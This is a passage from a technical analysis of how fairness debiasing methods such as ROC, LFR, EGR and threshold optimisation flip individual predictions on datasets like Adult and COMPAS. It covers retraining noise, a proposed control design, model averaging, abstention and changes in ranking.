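ROC did not change the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate in any of the three datasets. The published method accepts members of that group who fall inside its band and refuses members of the favoured group who do, so Krco and colleagues seem to have applied only the refusals.

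This lets us estimate the group sizes on COMPAS, which the study does not state. ROC lowered the white acceptance rate by 32.5 points and flipped 13.6% of all predictions. If every flip changed a white person's prediction from acceptance to refusal, white people made up about 42% of the sample (13.6 / 32.5).

With that share and a starting gap of 34.6 points, the smallest churn that reaches parity is about 14.5%, if the only change is to refuse some white people the model had accepted. If the number of acceptances has to stay the same, the minimum is about 17%. ROC's churn of 13.6% is slightly below 14.5% because it left a gap of two points.

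LFR, by contrast, lowered the white rate by 19.8 points and raised the non-white rate by 20.6 points. Because both changes are close to 20 points, they account for about 20% of all predictions whatever the group sizes. The remaining flips, about 4% of all predictions, offset each other within each group.

| | Share of predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Parity by refusing white people only | 14.5% |
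| Parity with the number of acceptances fixed | 17% |
| LFR's acceptance rates, without offsetting flips | 20% |
| LFR's actual churn | 24.5% |

LFR's churn was 11 points higher than ROC's. About 7 of those points come from larger net changes in the groups' acceptance rates, and about 4 come from flips that cancel out within a group. LFR changed both groups' acceptance rates instead of only the smaller group's, and it overshot parity, leaving non-white people with the higher rate.

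Some of the 11 points therefore reflect changes that improved parity. ROC kept its count low by predicting that many more white people would reoffend, and it gave no non-white person a more favorable prediction. LFR gave a more favorable prediction to at least a fifth of non-white people. Only the offsetting flips did nothing for parity, and some of those may have corrected errors.

The split between 7 and 4 is approximate because the acceptance rates seem to come from the 2023 version of the study and the churn figures from the 2024 revision. Dividing LFR's two acceptance rates on COMPAS gives a p%-rule of 90%, which matches the 2023 table, but the revision reports 96%. If the later LFR models ended closer to parity, they probably had a smaller net movement and more flips that offset each other.

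By the same calculation, adversarial debiasing had few offsetting flips. It changed 16.5% of predictions, and changes in acceptance rates account for about 15.5 of those 16.5 percentage points. Training a new model from the data therefore doesn't have to produce many needless flips, even when the training objective doesn't refer to the old model.

### Why the Dutch and Credit figures for ROC cannot be right

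The 2024 revision reports that ROC changed 47.7% of predictions on the Dutch data, which is incompatible with the acceptance rates. ROC moves everyone it flips within a group in the same direction, so the change in a group's acceptance rate equals the share of its predictions that flipped. The women's rate did not change and the men's fell by 34.5 points, so ROC could have changed at most 34.5% of all predictions, even if everyone in the data were a man.

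The 2023 version gives 17.2% for ROC on the same data. That figure is more credible, and it is consistent with the acceptance rates if there are about as many men as women.

ROC's reported churn on Credit is too low to match its reported acceptance rates. The revision gives a churn of 0.42%, but the acceptance rates show a drop of 5.5 points for men and 3.2 points for women, which would require at least 3.2% of predictions to change. The mistake could be in either table, since ROC's rule cannot lower the women's rate as the acceptance rates show.

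In the 2023 figures for the Dutch data, the choice of method made little difference. ROC changed 17.2% of predictions, adversarial debiasing 19.5% and LFR 19.9%. ROC and LFR also scored similarly on accuracy (76% and 75%) and the p%-rule (96% and 98%). With groups of equal size and a gap of 35.5 points, full parity requires changing at least 17.7% of predictions, so most of the changes were unavoidable whichever method the researchers used.

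Across all five datasets in the 2023 version, the methods for demographic parity differed by up to 10 points in churn. No method consistently changed the most predictions or the fewest.

### Equalized odds

The 2024 revision gives churn figures for equalized odds on all five datasets. The brackets show each model's accuracy, then its remaining unfairness on the equalized odds score, where 0 means no gap.

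| Dataset | Old model | TO | Adversarial | EGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | (84.5%, 0.11) | 4.6% (83.3%, 0.08) | 7.4% (83.4%, 0.07) | 16.4% (78.6%, 0.05) |
| Bank | (89.8%, 0.09) | 1.8% (88.9%, 0.09) | 9.6% (89.6%, 0.04) | 9.6% (88.3%, 0.04) |
| COMPAS | (73.9%, 0.49) | 11.5% (73.7%, 0.05) | 25.1% (64.5%, 0.08) | 29.9% (62.9%, 0.05) |
| Credit | (81.6%, 0.02) | 1.6% (81.3%, 0.01) | 6.0% (81.0%, 0.01) | 17.4% (75.1%, 0.02) |
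| Dutch | (82.9%, 0.34) | 13.3% (79.6%, 0.01) | 16.5% (74.0%, 0.01) | 23.0% (67.5%, 0.20) |

On Credit, TO and adversarial debiasing had nearly the same accuracy and fairness, but adversarial debiasing changed almost four times as many predictions. The old model was already close to equalized odds on this dataset. On Adult, the two methods again had similar scores, and their churn was 4.6% and 7.4%.

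TO and adversarial debiasing differ most in churn on COMPAS, where TO changed fewer than half as many predictions. TO was also 9 points more accurate and slightly fairer there, so it would be the better choice even without considering churn.

On the Bank dataset, TO changed only 1.8% of predictions, but it left the model as unfair as before. This explains its low churn, since a method can always change few predictions if it doesn't have to reduce unfairness.

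### Who gains and who loses

Methods that change similar numbers of predictions can also affect the two groups in opposite ways. On the Dutch data in the 2023 version, the two methods for equalized odds, adversarial debiasing and TO, changed 12.3% and 13.4% of predictions. Under adversarial debiasing, 74% of the changes were women gaining a favourable prediction, while under TO, 71% were men losing one. The comparison is not exact, because TO was also 4 points more accurate.

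TO's published percentages for this comparison add up to only 85%. The missing 15% were probably cases where women lost a favourable prediction, because the table lists no such cases even though the true positive rate for women fell from 75% to 69%.

Some flips move a group's acceptance rate away from parity, by refusing someone in the disadvantaged group or accepting someone in the favoured group. On the Adult dataset, these made up 37% of EGR's flips and 15% of LFR's. Each can cancel one flip towards parity, so up to 74% of EGR's flips and 30% of LFR's offset one another.

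Krco and colleagues suggest that such flips may be side effects of larger changes that keep the model accurate. That is plausible for LFR, whose accuracy on Adult was close to that of the other methods, but less plausible for EGR, which was 7 points less accurate than the old model.

Models that are equally fair by the p%-rule can accept very different numbers of people. On Adult, the old model accepted 28% of men and 9% of women. LFR accepted about 17–18% of both groups, while ROC accepted about 9% of both. ROC therefore reached near-parity by cutting men's acceptance rate by about two thirds, without raising women's.

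Adult has about twice as many men as women, so achieving parity by refusing more men changes about 12% of all predictions, while accepting more women instead could have achieved it by changing about 6%. On COMPAS, taking favourable predictions away from the favoured group changed the fewest predictions because that group was the smaller one. This helps explain why no method has the lowest churn on every dataset.

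Krco and colleagues point out that a change in the number of acceptances can be a problem in hiring. If an employer had one job for each person the old model accepted on Adult, switching to the ROC model would leave more than half the jobs unfilled. The employer would have to lower the threshold to fill them, which would flip more decisions.

### Whether different methods change the same people

Krco and colleagues also checked whether the methods changed predictions for the same people. They divided the number of people whose predictions every method changed by the number whose predictions at least one method changed, a measure called *intersection over union*. A value of 100% would mean that all the methods changed the same people's predictions. In the 2024 revision, the values were below 9%.

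Whether an applicant gets a different decision depends heavily on which method the organisation picks. But the 9% figure makes the methods look more different than a comparison of any two would. A person counts towards the overlap only if every method changes their decision, so each additional method can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged. The 2023 version compared fewer methods, and all but two of its values were below 30%.

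The methods also disagree partly because they flip decisions in different directions. On COMPAS, all of ROC's flips were refusals of white people, while about half of LFR's were acceptances of non-white people. Even if LFR had refused only white people whom ROC also refused, the two methods' flips could have overlapped by at most about 40%.

Chance in training also accounts for part of the low overlap between methods, since most of them change decisions for partly different people each time they run. The low overlap therefore doesn't prove that each method consistently affects a particular set of people.

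### Evidence from later studies

Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024), from the same research group at the insurer AXA, later compared methods in a way that better accounts for differences in accuracy and fairness. In *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, they ran each method with many settings on COMPAS and on data about American law students. They sorted the resulting models into four levels of accuracy and four of fairness, and compared churn only among models at the same level of both. Churn again differed between methods. It was lowest for their own method, which penalizes changes to the old model's scores.

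In their 2025 follow-up, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that the differences were small among the least fair models and larger among fairer ones. This makes sense because a method that does little to reduce bias stays close to the old model. The models are still only loosely matched on fairness in places. One fairness level for the law student data covers p%-rule values from 56% to 72%, so two models at that level can differ by up to 16 percentage points. The researchers were also testing their own method, so these studies are not an independent replication.

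*Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of the multiplicity paper mentioned earlier, independently supports the broader point. It shows that debiasing only for group fairness and accuracy can increase how much models disagree about individuals, even while the group scores still look good. However, it compares debiased models with each other, not with an old model.

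In *Stochastic Fairness Interventions Are Arbitrary*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2025) studied debiasing methods that make some decisions randomly, as EGR does. They found that the risk of an arbitrary decision can differ between groups. Two groups with the same acceptance rate may therefore face different levels of uncertainty about individual outcomes.

The most detailed recent counts come from student records at a public college in Ontario. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that predicts which new students will complete their programme, so that advisers can contact those who may not. The researchers could not access the college's vendor-supplied system, so they built a similar model and tested six post-processing methods on 42,138 students. Before debiasing, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic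 students, a gap of 16 percentage points.

| Method | How it works | Predictions changed | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalibrates scores separately for each group | 0 | 16.0 points |
| MBS | Flips predictions with a high estimated bias | 76 (0.2%) | 15.6 points |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces predictions that seem to depend on the group | 706 (1.7%) | 20.0 points |
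| GetFair | Moves one threshold for everyone | 942 (2.2%) | 12.2 points |
| ROC | Relabels borderline cases by group | 1,141 (2.7%) | 20.8 points |
| GBCP | Sets group thresholds so that about half of each group passes | 15,485 (36.7%) | 3.4 points |

The final gaps are too different for this to replicate the original experiment, but the table shows that a churn figure alone isn't enough to judge whether a method reduced the gap. ROC and GetFair changed similar numbers of predictions, but GetFair narrowed the gap and ROC widened it.

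ROC failed because the researchers' version treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. That group was international students, who already had the higher predicted success rate. When the researchers favoured the group with the lower rate, ROC narrowed the gap to 8.6 points. The bias mitigation method also treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, but correcting this left it with no predictions to change.

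GBCP came closest to parity but flipped far more predictions than necessary. International students made up 42% of the sample, so parity required changing only about 7% of predictions. GBCP changed 37% because its target was a 50% success rate in both groups, which lowered both rates sharply. The changes in the two rates account for practically all of its flips, so almost none offset each other. A method can therefore have very high excess churn even when all its flips within each group go in the same direction.

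Flagging half of new students would have been impractical for the college as well as disruptive. McConvey and colleagues calculate that, with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

Other evidence suggests that fair models do not always disagree widely. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined sets of simple scoring rules for predicting reoffending. The rules had similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. Nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from every rule, and the disagreements were concentrated among people close to the threshold. The rules differed in structure but mostly made errors about the same people, which limits how often their predictions can differ.

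That study compared rules from a single method, so it does not show how much predictions change when an organisation switches to a different kind of method. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined software projects on GitHub and found developers using pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods for the same task, credit approval.

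## Separating the effect of debiasing from retraining noise

When an organisation replaces a biased model with a newly trained one, some decisions would flip even without debiasing. Training involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting values and the order of the training data, so two runs of the same procedure rarely produce identical models. The churn between the old model and the debiased one therefore includes this *retraining noise* and overstates the effect of debiasing.

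*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* measured this noise in a task unrelated to fairness by training an image classifier five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy stayed close to 91.7%, but any two runs disagreed on about 8% of the photographs. Giving every run the same starting values lowered the disagreement to about 6%. Fixing the order of the data as well removed it on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors, the usual hardware for neural networks, 3.7% of predictions still differed.

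Fixing the random seed makes a model's results repeatable, but the decisions are no less arbitrary, because another equally valid seed would have given some people a different outcome.

### A control for retraining noise

To find out how much of the churn comes from debiasing, an organisation can run a control:

1. Train the old recipe again several times, with no fairness aim. Ten runs give 45 pairs of models.
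2. Run all the models on the same new applicants and average the churn over the pairs. This is the retraining noise of the old recipe.
3. Do the same for the debiasing recipe.
4. Average the churn between the old-recipe models and the debiased models, and compare it with the two noise figures.

The control runs should include every change planned for the replacement model except the debiasing. If the debiased model will be trained on newer data, the retrained copies of the old model should be too. Otherwise the measured effect of debiasing will include the effect of the new data.

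Suppose a lender with 1,000 applicants is considering two debiasing methods, A and B. Under the old training recipe and both methods, the same 100 borderline applicants each have a 50% chance of acceptance, depending on the random seed. Method A also accepts, in every run, 100 people whom the old recipe always refuses. Method B instead gives 200 such people a 50% chance each. Both methods accept 100 more people on average than the old recipe.

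| Average number of differing decisions | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model and debiased model | 150 | 150 |
| Two runs of the old recipe | 50 | 50 |
| Two runs of the debiasing recipe | 50 | 150 |

Raw churn is 15% for both methods, and in both cases 50 of the 150 flips are among borderline applicants whose decisions would have been just as unstable after ordinary retraining. Subtracting the old recipe's noise leaves 100 flips for each method, so they still look the same. Only the last row shows that A consistently helps the same 100 people, while chance determines which of 200 people B helps.

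A short calculation combines the three rows. For one applicant, let *a* be the probability that a run of the old recipe accepts her, and *b* the probability that a run of the debiasing recipe does. If the runs are independent, the probabilities of disagreement are

- 2*a*(1 − *a*) for two runs of the old recipe
- 2*b*(1 − *b*) for two runs of the debiasing recipe
- *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) for one run of each

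Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*a* − *b*)². This is zero if debiasing doesn't change her chances and 1 if it turns a certain refusal into a certain acceptance. The sum over all applicants is 150 − 50 = 100 for method A and 150 − 100 = 50 for method B. B scores lower because a change from 0% to 50% counts only a quarter as much as a change from 0% to 100%.

When ROC and TO adjust the output of the model already in use, they don't retrain it, so retraining noise adds nothing to their churn and they need a different control. For methods that decide some cases randomly, such as EGR and some versions of TO, the organisation should also run the finished system twice on the same applicants and count how many decisions differ.

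### How large the noise can be

Watson-Daniels and colleagues used data closer to lending to measure churn from ordinary model updates. They trained one neural network on part of a dataset and another on all of it, without aiming for fairness in either. They also retrained networks with different seeds and measured *ambiguity*, the share of cases on which at least two of the models disagree.

| Dataset | Churn after adding 5% of the data | Churn after adding half of the data | Ambiguity across seeds |
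|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2.8% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Credit (default) | 2.9% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| HMDA (mortgages) | 0.7% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Adversarial debiasing for equalized odds flipped 7.4% of predictions on Adult in the experiment by Krco and colleagues. Noise of 3% to 6% would be a large part of that, but we can't subtract one figure from the other because the two studies used different networks. Ambiguity also tends to rise with the number of models, unlike average churn between pairs, because each extra model can only add disagreements.

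Choosing a different seed for the old model doesn't reduce expected churn. Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that all runs of the same random training procedure have the same expected churn against a future model. Networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty didn't solve the problem either, with ambiguity between 10% and 14%.

Retraining with different random seeds can, however, help predict which decisions are unstable. On Adult and Credit, the cases on which the retrained models disagreed included 73% and 85% of those that flipped after the small update, and 58% and 47% of those that flipped after the large one. Before debiasing, a team could list the applicants on whom retrained models disagree and treat later flips among them as possible noise. Debiasing may not have caused all the other flips, since about half of the flips after the large update, which involved no debiasing,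 were also outside the list.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured noise person by person. They trained 101 models, each on a random resample of the training data, and calculated each person's *self-consistency*, the probability that two of the models agree about that person. If *B*₁ of the *B* models predict "yes" and *B*₀ predict "no",

self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ ÷ (*B*(*B* − 1))

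A person scores 1 if all 101 models agree about them and about 0.5 if the models split 51 to 50. One minus the average self-consistency is the expected churn between two runs, so this measure is another form of the same control. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* later extended it to any finite set of models.

On COMPAS, nearly a quarter of people had a self-consistency of about 0.5 with random forests (models that combine many decision trees), and about half were below 0.7. Two such forests must therefore disagree about roughly 20% of people or more. That is higher than the 13.6% churn that Krco and colleagues found for ROC on COMPAS and close to the 24.5% for LFR. A churn of 20% can therefore arise without any debiasing, although random forests on resampled data are probably noisier than the neural networks in their experiment.

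### Which flips recur from run to run

Krco and colleagues ran each debiasing method ten times and counted the people whose prediction flipped in every run. The table shows their results for demographic parity on two datasets.

| Method | Adult, average flips | Adult, flips in every run | COMPAS, average flips | COMPAS, flips in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
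| TO | 8.6% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial | 11.6% | 4.2% | 16.5% | 1.5% |
| LFR | 11.7% | 2.4% | 24.5% | 3.3% |
| EGR | 18.9% | 0.06% | 31.1% | 29.7% |

The test half of the Adult dataset contains about 24,400 people. EGR flipped the predictions for about 4,600 of them in an average run, but for only about 15 people in every run. ROC is deterministic, so it flipped the same predictions, about 2,700, in all ten runs.

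For someone assessed with EGR, the outcome can depend on a random number. Suppose the old model refuses an applicant and the debiased system accepts her in five runs out of ten. Nothing in her application explains the difference between runs. The lender can't say that fairness required accepting her either, because the runs that refused her were about as fair overall.

Flipping in every run is a strict test. A person with a 90% chance of flipping in each run would flip in all of them only 35% of the time, and a person with a 50% chance would do so about once in 1,000 times. The figure of 0.06% therefore means that almost nobody's prediction is close to certain to flip, but it doesn't show that EGR picks people entirely at random.

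One of EGR's results on COMPAS is an exception. In the other nine combinations of dataset and fairness criterion, at most 0.16% of people flipped in every run, including 0.07% on COMPAS under equalized odds. The exception might be explained by EGR's random mixture giving nearly all its weight to one model, which would make it behave almost like a fixed model. Results for LFR and adversarial debiasing also varied by dataset. On Bank, LFR flipped an average of 8.8% of predictions per run, and 7.3% flipped in every run.

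A decision that flips in every debiased run didn't necessarily flip because of debiasing. Krco and colleagues compared all ten runs with one fixed old model and didn't report how much retrained copies of that model disagreed. If the old model refused someone whom nearly every other run would accept, each debiased model may reverse that refusal, but ordinary retraining might too. Retraining the old model without debiasing, as a control, would reveal such cases.

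A stable method can still make the wrong changes. In the college study by McConvey and colleagues, the bias mitigation method that widened the gap between international and domestic students changed the same number of predictions with each of 20 random seeds.

### How a fairness constraint can add disagreement

In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long and colleagues show that a fairness requirement can make models disagree more, even though it rules some of them out. They trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, applied a debiasing method to each, and compared how much they disagreed before and after. They repeated this with three model types on data about American high-school students, Brazilian exam candidates and the people in Adult.

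In a task that predicted student performance, the ten original models mostly agreed. After EGR, the models gave consistent predictions for about half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was close to a coin flip. Accuracy and fairness scores did not reveal this disagreement. On the Brazilian data, debiasing cut the average gap in true and false positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Disagreement was about the same whether the fairness constraint was strict or loose.

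The size of the increase is less certain than its existence. Long and colleagues measured how much each person's score varied between runs. The original models gave graded scores, while most EGR scores were close to 0 or 1. If an applicant's score moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the decision flips even though the score has hardly changed. A move from 0 to 1 also flips the decision once, but the variation in the score is 50 times as large. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from the scores becoming more extreme.

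ROC also increased disagreement in this study, although it was perfectly stable in the experiment by Krco and colleagues. The results differ because Krco and colleagues applied ROC repeatedly to one old model, while Long and colleagues applied it to ten retrained ones. A small difference in score between retrained models can move an applicant into or out of ROC's band. ROC's flips are therefore repeatable as long as the organisation keeps the same old model.

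Long and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to explain how a fairness constraint can add disagreement. Each person has a single measurement, and the model accepts everyone above a threshold. Without the constraint, a threshold of 0 makes fewer errors than any other. But its average gap in true and false positive rates is 0.15, and the constraint allows at most 0.10, which rules out 0 and the thresholds around it. The best remaining choices are one threshold below 0 and one above it, which are equally accurate and equally fair. Anyone whose measurement lies between the two is accepted under the lower threshold and rejected under the higher one.

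An exact tie like this is unlikely in real data, but a near tie has the same effect, because a small random difference in training can decide which threshold is chosen. The researchers also prove how much models can disagree when fairness means equal accuracy in every group. If models are wrong in 10% of cases, ten of them can each be wrong about a different tenth of every group. All ten are equally accurate and perfectly fair by this criterion, yet every person gets conflicting predictions. These are constructed models, and ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a set.

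Not every debiasing method caused this problem. Long and colleagues also tested Leveraging, a post-processing method that Chzhen and colleagues published in 2019. Its models agreed on 90% of the samples in the Brazilian data, and Long and colleagues saw no cause for concern about arbitrariness.

### More room for error means more flips

Debiasing often costs some accuracy, and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* shows how this affects individual decisions. It considers every possible set of yes-or-no decisions whose expected accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best achievable. If *p* is a person's true probability of the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan, then in a large dataset the share of these models that flip the best model's decision about that person is

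flip probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*C* × |2*p* − 1|))

The term |2*p* − 1| measures how certain the outcome is, from 0 for an even chance to 1 for certainty. *C* depends on the dataset and falls as the tolerance rises. If certainty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *C* is about 29 for a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and about 6.4 for a tolerance of 2 points. The formula then gives these flip probabilities:

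| True probability of repaying | Tolerance of 0.1 points | Tolerance of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 22% |
| 70% | below 0.01% | 7% |
| 90% | below 0.01% | 0.6% |

A higher tolerance therefore flips more decisions, including some for people further from the threshold. With a tolerance of 2 points, the average flip probability was about 7% on Adult and 5% on a health dataset, compared with 12% on the German credit data. These figures include models that ordinary training wouldn't produce, so they don't measure the retraining noise of a particular training procedure.

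The study also includes a comparison much like the control described above. On the German credit data, a tolerance of 0.4 points was enough to reach demographic parity. At that tolerance, a randomly chosen model flipped an average of 6.2% of women's decisions and 5.1% of men's, while the model that minimised the gap flipped 11.6% and 3.3%. Debiasing therefore flipped women's decisions about twice as often as a random choice among equally accurate models, and men's less often.

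### Noise in the fairness gap

Retraining can change the fairness gap as well as the decisions. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) notes that Ganesh and colleagues found substantial variation in group fairness scores between training runs. *Different Horses for Different Courses* reports large variation in the fairness that debiasing methods achieve, and finds that most of them can perform about equally well if each is tuned. A comparison that uses one seed and one choice of settings can therefore favour a method by luck.

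Cooper and colleagues argue that much of the unfairness in common test datasets is noise. When they combined many models and left out people the models disagreed about, the gaps in error rates between groups nearly vanished in almost every task, without any debiasing. Adult was one of two exceptions. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates was between 1.8 and 3 percentage points.

An organisation still can't ignore a gap in its own model. Krco and colleagues' old model for COMPAS had gaps of about 24 points in both true and false positive rates. Cooper and colleagues didn't use race as an input, which may explain part of the difference. They also looked at error rates, and equal error rates don't guarantee demographic parity. The people a deployed model assesses are affected by that particular model, even if another training run would have treated the groups more equally.

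An organisation that retrains the model with the old recipe as a control can measure the fairness gap in each run with almost no extra work. If the gap is large in every run, the recipe needs debiasing, but if only the deployed model has a large gap, ordinary retraining might remove it.

### Averaging models and abstaining

Averaging the scores of many models reduces the influence of any one seed. Long and colleagues trained up to 30 debiased models and used their average score. They needed 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American high-school data to reduce the variation in scores to that of the original models. The averaged models remained fair in these tests, although the researchers couldn't prove that averaging always preserves fairness.

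The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of models. If a person's score is 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half, its standard deviation is 0.5. Averaging 17 models reduces this to 0.12, and averaging 30 reduces it to 0.09. By the study's formula, it takes about 220 models to guarantee with 95% probability that two averages for the same person differ by less than 0.2.

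Averaging doesn't settle every decision, however. If 60% of runs would accept an applicant, a majority vote of 17 models accepts her about 80% of the time, and a vote of 101 models about 98% of the time. But if exactly half of the runs would accept her, her average score converges to the threshold, and the vote accepts her only half the time, however many models take part.

For such people, Cooper and colleagues propose that the system *abstain*, giving no prediction and leaving the decision to some other process. In their experiments, it abstained whenever self-consistency was below 0.75, which means that at least 87 of 101 models must agree before the system makes a prediction.

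On Adult, single random forests were wrong in 17% of cases. The combined system was wrong in 8% of the cases it decided, while the error rate among those it declined to decide was close to 40%. Abstaining therefore avoided many predictions that would have been wrong as well as arbitrary.

The main drawback is the number of cases left undecided. On COMPAS, almost half of the people would fall below the 0.75 limit. Cooper and colleagues reduced abstentions by first averaging models in groups and then comparing those groups, but this raised the error rate on Adult from 8% to 14%. The system can also abstain more often for one group of people than another, as it did for men on Adult.

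Someone still has to decide the remaining cases, and human reviewers may be inconsistent too. It is also unclear how much disagreement between models matters when a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that earlier research had largely not tested this.

The amount of computing needed depends on the type of model. Cooper and colleagues trained several million models in about ten hours of computing, so training 30 or 100 models is feasible for most data in table form. For large neural networks, repeated training may take too much computing, and every prediction then requires running all the models.

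Averaging also can't remove the noise in the old model. The deployed model was a single run, and some of its borderline decisions depended on chance. In the worked example, suppose the lender replaces that model with a perfectly stable version of method A. Each of the 100 borderline applicants would get the same decision every time the model was retrained, but for about 50 of them it would still differ from the old model's decision.

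## Finding who is affected and judging whether the changes are justified

Once an organisation knows how many decisions flipped, it still has to find out who was affected, which it can do by comparing the people whose decisions changed with those whose decisions stayed the same. Judging whether the changes were justified is harder, because that depends partly on whether the old model ranked people correctly within each group, and the organisation can't determine this from the data alone.

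### Describing the flipped cases

One way to describe the flips is to train a second, much simpler model to predict which cases flip, and then read its rules. A decision tree suits this purpose because each path through it is a list of conditions, such as "self-employed, with less than two years at the current address". The lender with 1,000 applicants could do the following:

1. Take the 220 applicants whom the old model accepted and mark the 76 who lost their loan.
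2. Train a small tree to predict the marks from the application data.
3. Test its rules on new applicants.
4. Do the same for the 780 refused applicants, marking the 76 who gained a loan.

Two trees work better than one because only accepted applicants can lose a loan, so a single tree for everyone would mostly relearn which people the old model accepted.

Suppose one rule covers 50 of the 220 accepted applicants, and 30 of those 50 lost their loan. The rule's *precision* is 60%, compared with a loss rate of 35% among all accepted applicants. Its *recall* is 39%, because it covers 30 of the 76 applicants who lost their loan. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because, with a churn of 15.2%, a tree that predicts "no flip" for everyone is 84.8% accurate but identifies none of the applicants whose decisions changed.

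*Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation* (Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues, 2023) tried this approach with seven debiasing methods on the Adult and Bank datasets and a synthetic dataset of 4,000 job applicants. One of its rules predicts an unfavourable change for applicants who speak no foreign language, have a bachelor's degree with a grade between 55 and 68, play rugby and applied to company C.

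They report that the methods harmed 5.7% to 21.1% of people, depending on the method and dataset. But these figures don't measure harm from debiasing, because the researchers compared the debiased predictions with the recorded outcomes instead of the old model's predictions. A person counts as harmed if the recorded outcome is favourable and the debiased prediction is not, even if the old model made the same mistake, so a debiased model that changed no predictions would still appear to harm people. On the Bank dataset, the old model and six of the seven debiased models were all about 90% accurate, so the old model probably made many of the same errors.

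We can tell from accuracy alone that some methods changed many predictions. On the job data, the old model was right in 83% of cases and LFR in 67%, so LFR changed at least 16% of predictions.

The trees also found fewer of the affected people than the paper suggests. The paper reports a precision of 33.9% for unfavourable changes in the tree with the rugby rule, but this figure must be recall. Averaging recall across classes, weighted by each class's share of cases, gives a tree's accuracy, which is not generally true of precision. Averaging the reported figures this way gives 74.5%, almost exactly the tree's reported accuracy of 74.6%. The tree therefore found about a third of the people it was meant to find. In 10 of the 21 combinations of method and dataset, the tree found fewer than 1% of them because it predicted "no change" for nearly everyone. Giving the rarer cases more weight in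 training would reduce this problem.

Krco and colleagues compared debiased predictions with the old model's and looked for features that distinguish the people whose predictions one method flipped from those flipped by another, leaving out anyone flipped by both. On Adult, a linear model separated the women flipped by LFR from those flipped by adversarial debiasing with an AUC of 0.95. Given one random woman from each set, the model can tell which is which 95% of the time. The two sets differed mainly in marital status, relationship status and education. For men flipped by LFR versus ROC, the AUC was 0.91, and LFR flipped more men from outside the United States and more men with high capital gains.

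These profiles changed when Krco and colleagues retrained the methods, and the same features no longer stood out. The results therefore don't show that LFR generally affects immigrants more than ROC does. A profile describes one trained model, so the organisation should profile the exact model it plans to deploy and repeat this after any retraining.

In an exploratory comparison, Krco and colleagues found that, for most methods, flips were concentrated among people for whom the old model's confidence was lowest. Any profile of the people affected may therefore partly describe people near the threshold. To find out whether self-employed applicants fare worse than others, the lender would need to compare them with applicants who had similar old scores.

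### People whom debiasing leaves out

Examining only the people whose decisions changed can miss those whose decisions should have changed but did not. Krco and colleagues looked for these people by dividing the Adult data into ten equal age bands and calculating the p%-rule within each. The debiased models scored above 90% overall, but all except ROC, which did slightly better, scored below 50% in the two youngest bands, which cover people under 26. So under most methods, a young woman was still less than half as likely as a young man to receive a favourable prediction.

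The ratio can exaggerate the number of people involved. Few people under 26 earn more than $50,000, so a model will accept few of them. If it accepted 2% of young men and 0.9% of young women, the p%-rule would be 45%, but the gap would be only 1.1 percentage points, and fewer than 1% of decisions in that age band would have to change to close it. An organisation that checks subgroups should therefore look at the acceptance rates as well as the ratio. If the gap is real, closing it will require additional flips, which a method chosen for low overall churn might not make.

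### Changes in the order of applicants

Debiasing can also change who ranks ahead of whom within a group. If a model keeps the men in their old order and only moves their threshold, all their flips go in the same direction. Flips in both directions within a group therefore require a new order or some randomness. In the lender's example, 16 men gained a loan and 64 lost one, so each of those 16 men moved ahead of all 64.

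Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, measured such reordering with *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means half of the pairs switched places, and −1 means the order is completely reversed. At 0.73, about 86% of pairs keep their order.

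The researchers trained neural networks on five datasets and compared the old model's scores with those from several debiasing methods. Besides LFR and adversarial debiasing, they tested the disparate impact remover (DIR), which adjusts the training data while keeping the order within each group, and the meta fair classifier (MFC), which takes a fairness criterion as an input to training. The brackets show tau within the disadvantaged group, then within the favoured group.

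| Dataset | LFR | DIR | Adversarial | MFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.32 (0.00, 0.03) | 0.77 (0.73, 0.76) | 0.73 (0.78, 0.81) | 0.64 (0.64, 0.66) |
| COMPAS | 0.41 (0.15, 0.53) | 0.92 (0.88, 0.96) | 0.81 (0.93, 0.95) | 0.91 (0.90, 0.94) |
| Dutch | 0.36 (−0.01, 0.00) | 0.99 (0.99, 0.99) | 0.81 (0.81, 0.91) | 0.82 (0.85, 0.79) |
| Law school | 0.57 (0.62, 0.52) | 0.87 (0.88, 0.86) | 0.91 (0.90, 0.91) | −0.76 (−0.87, −0.74) |
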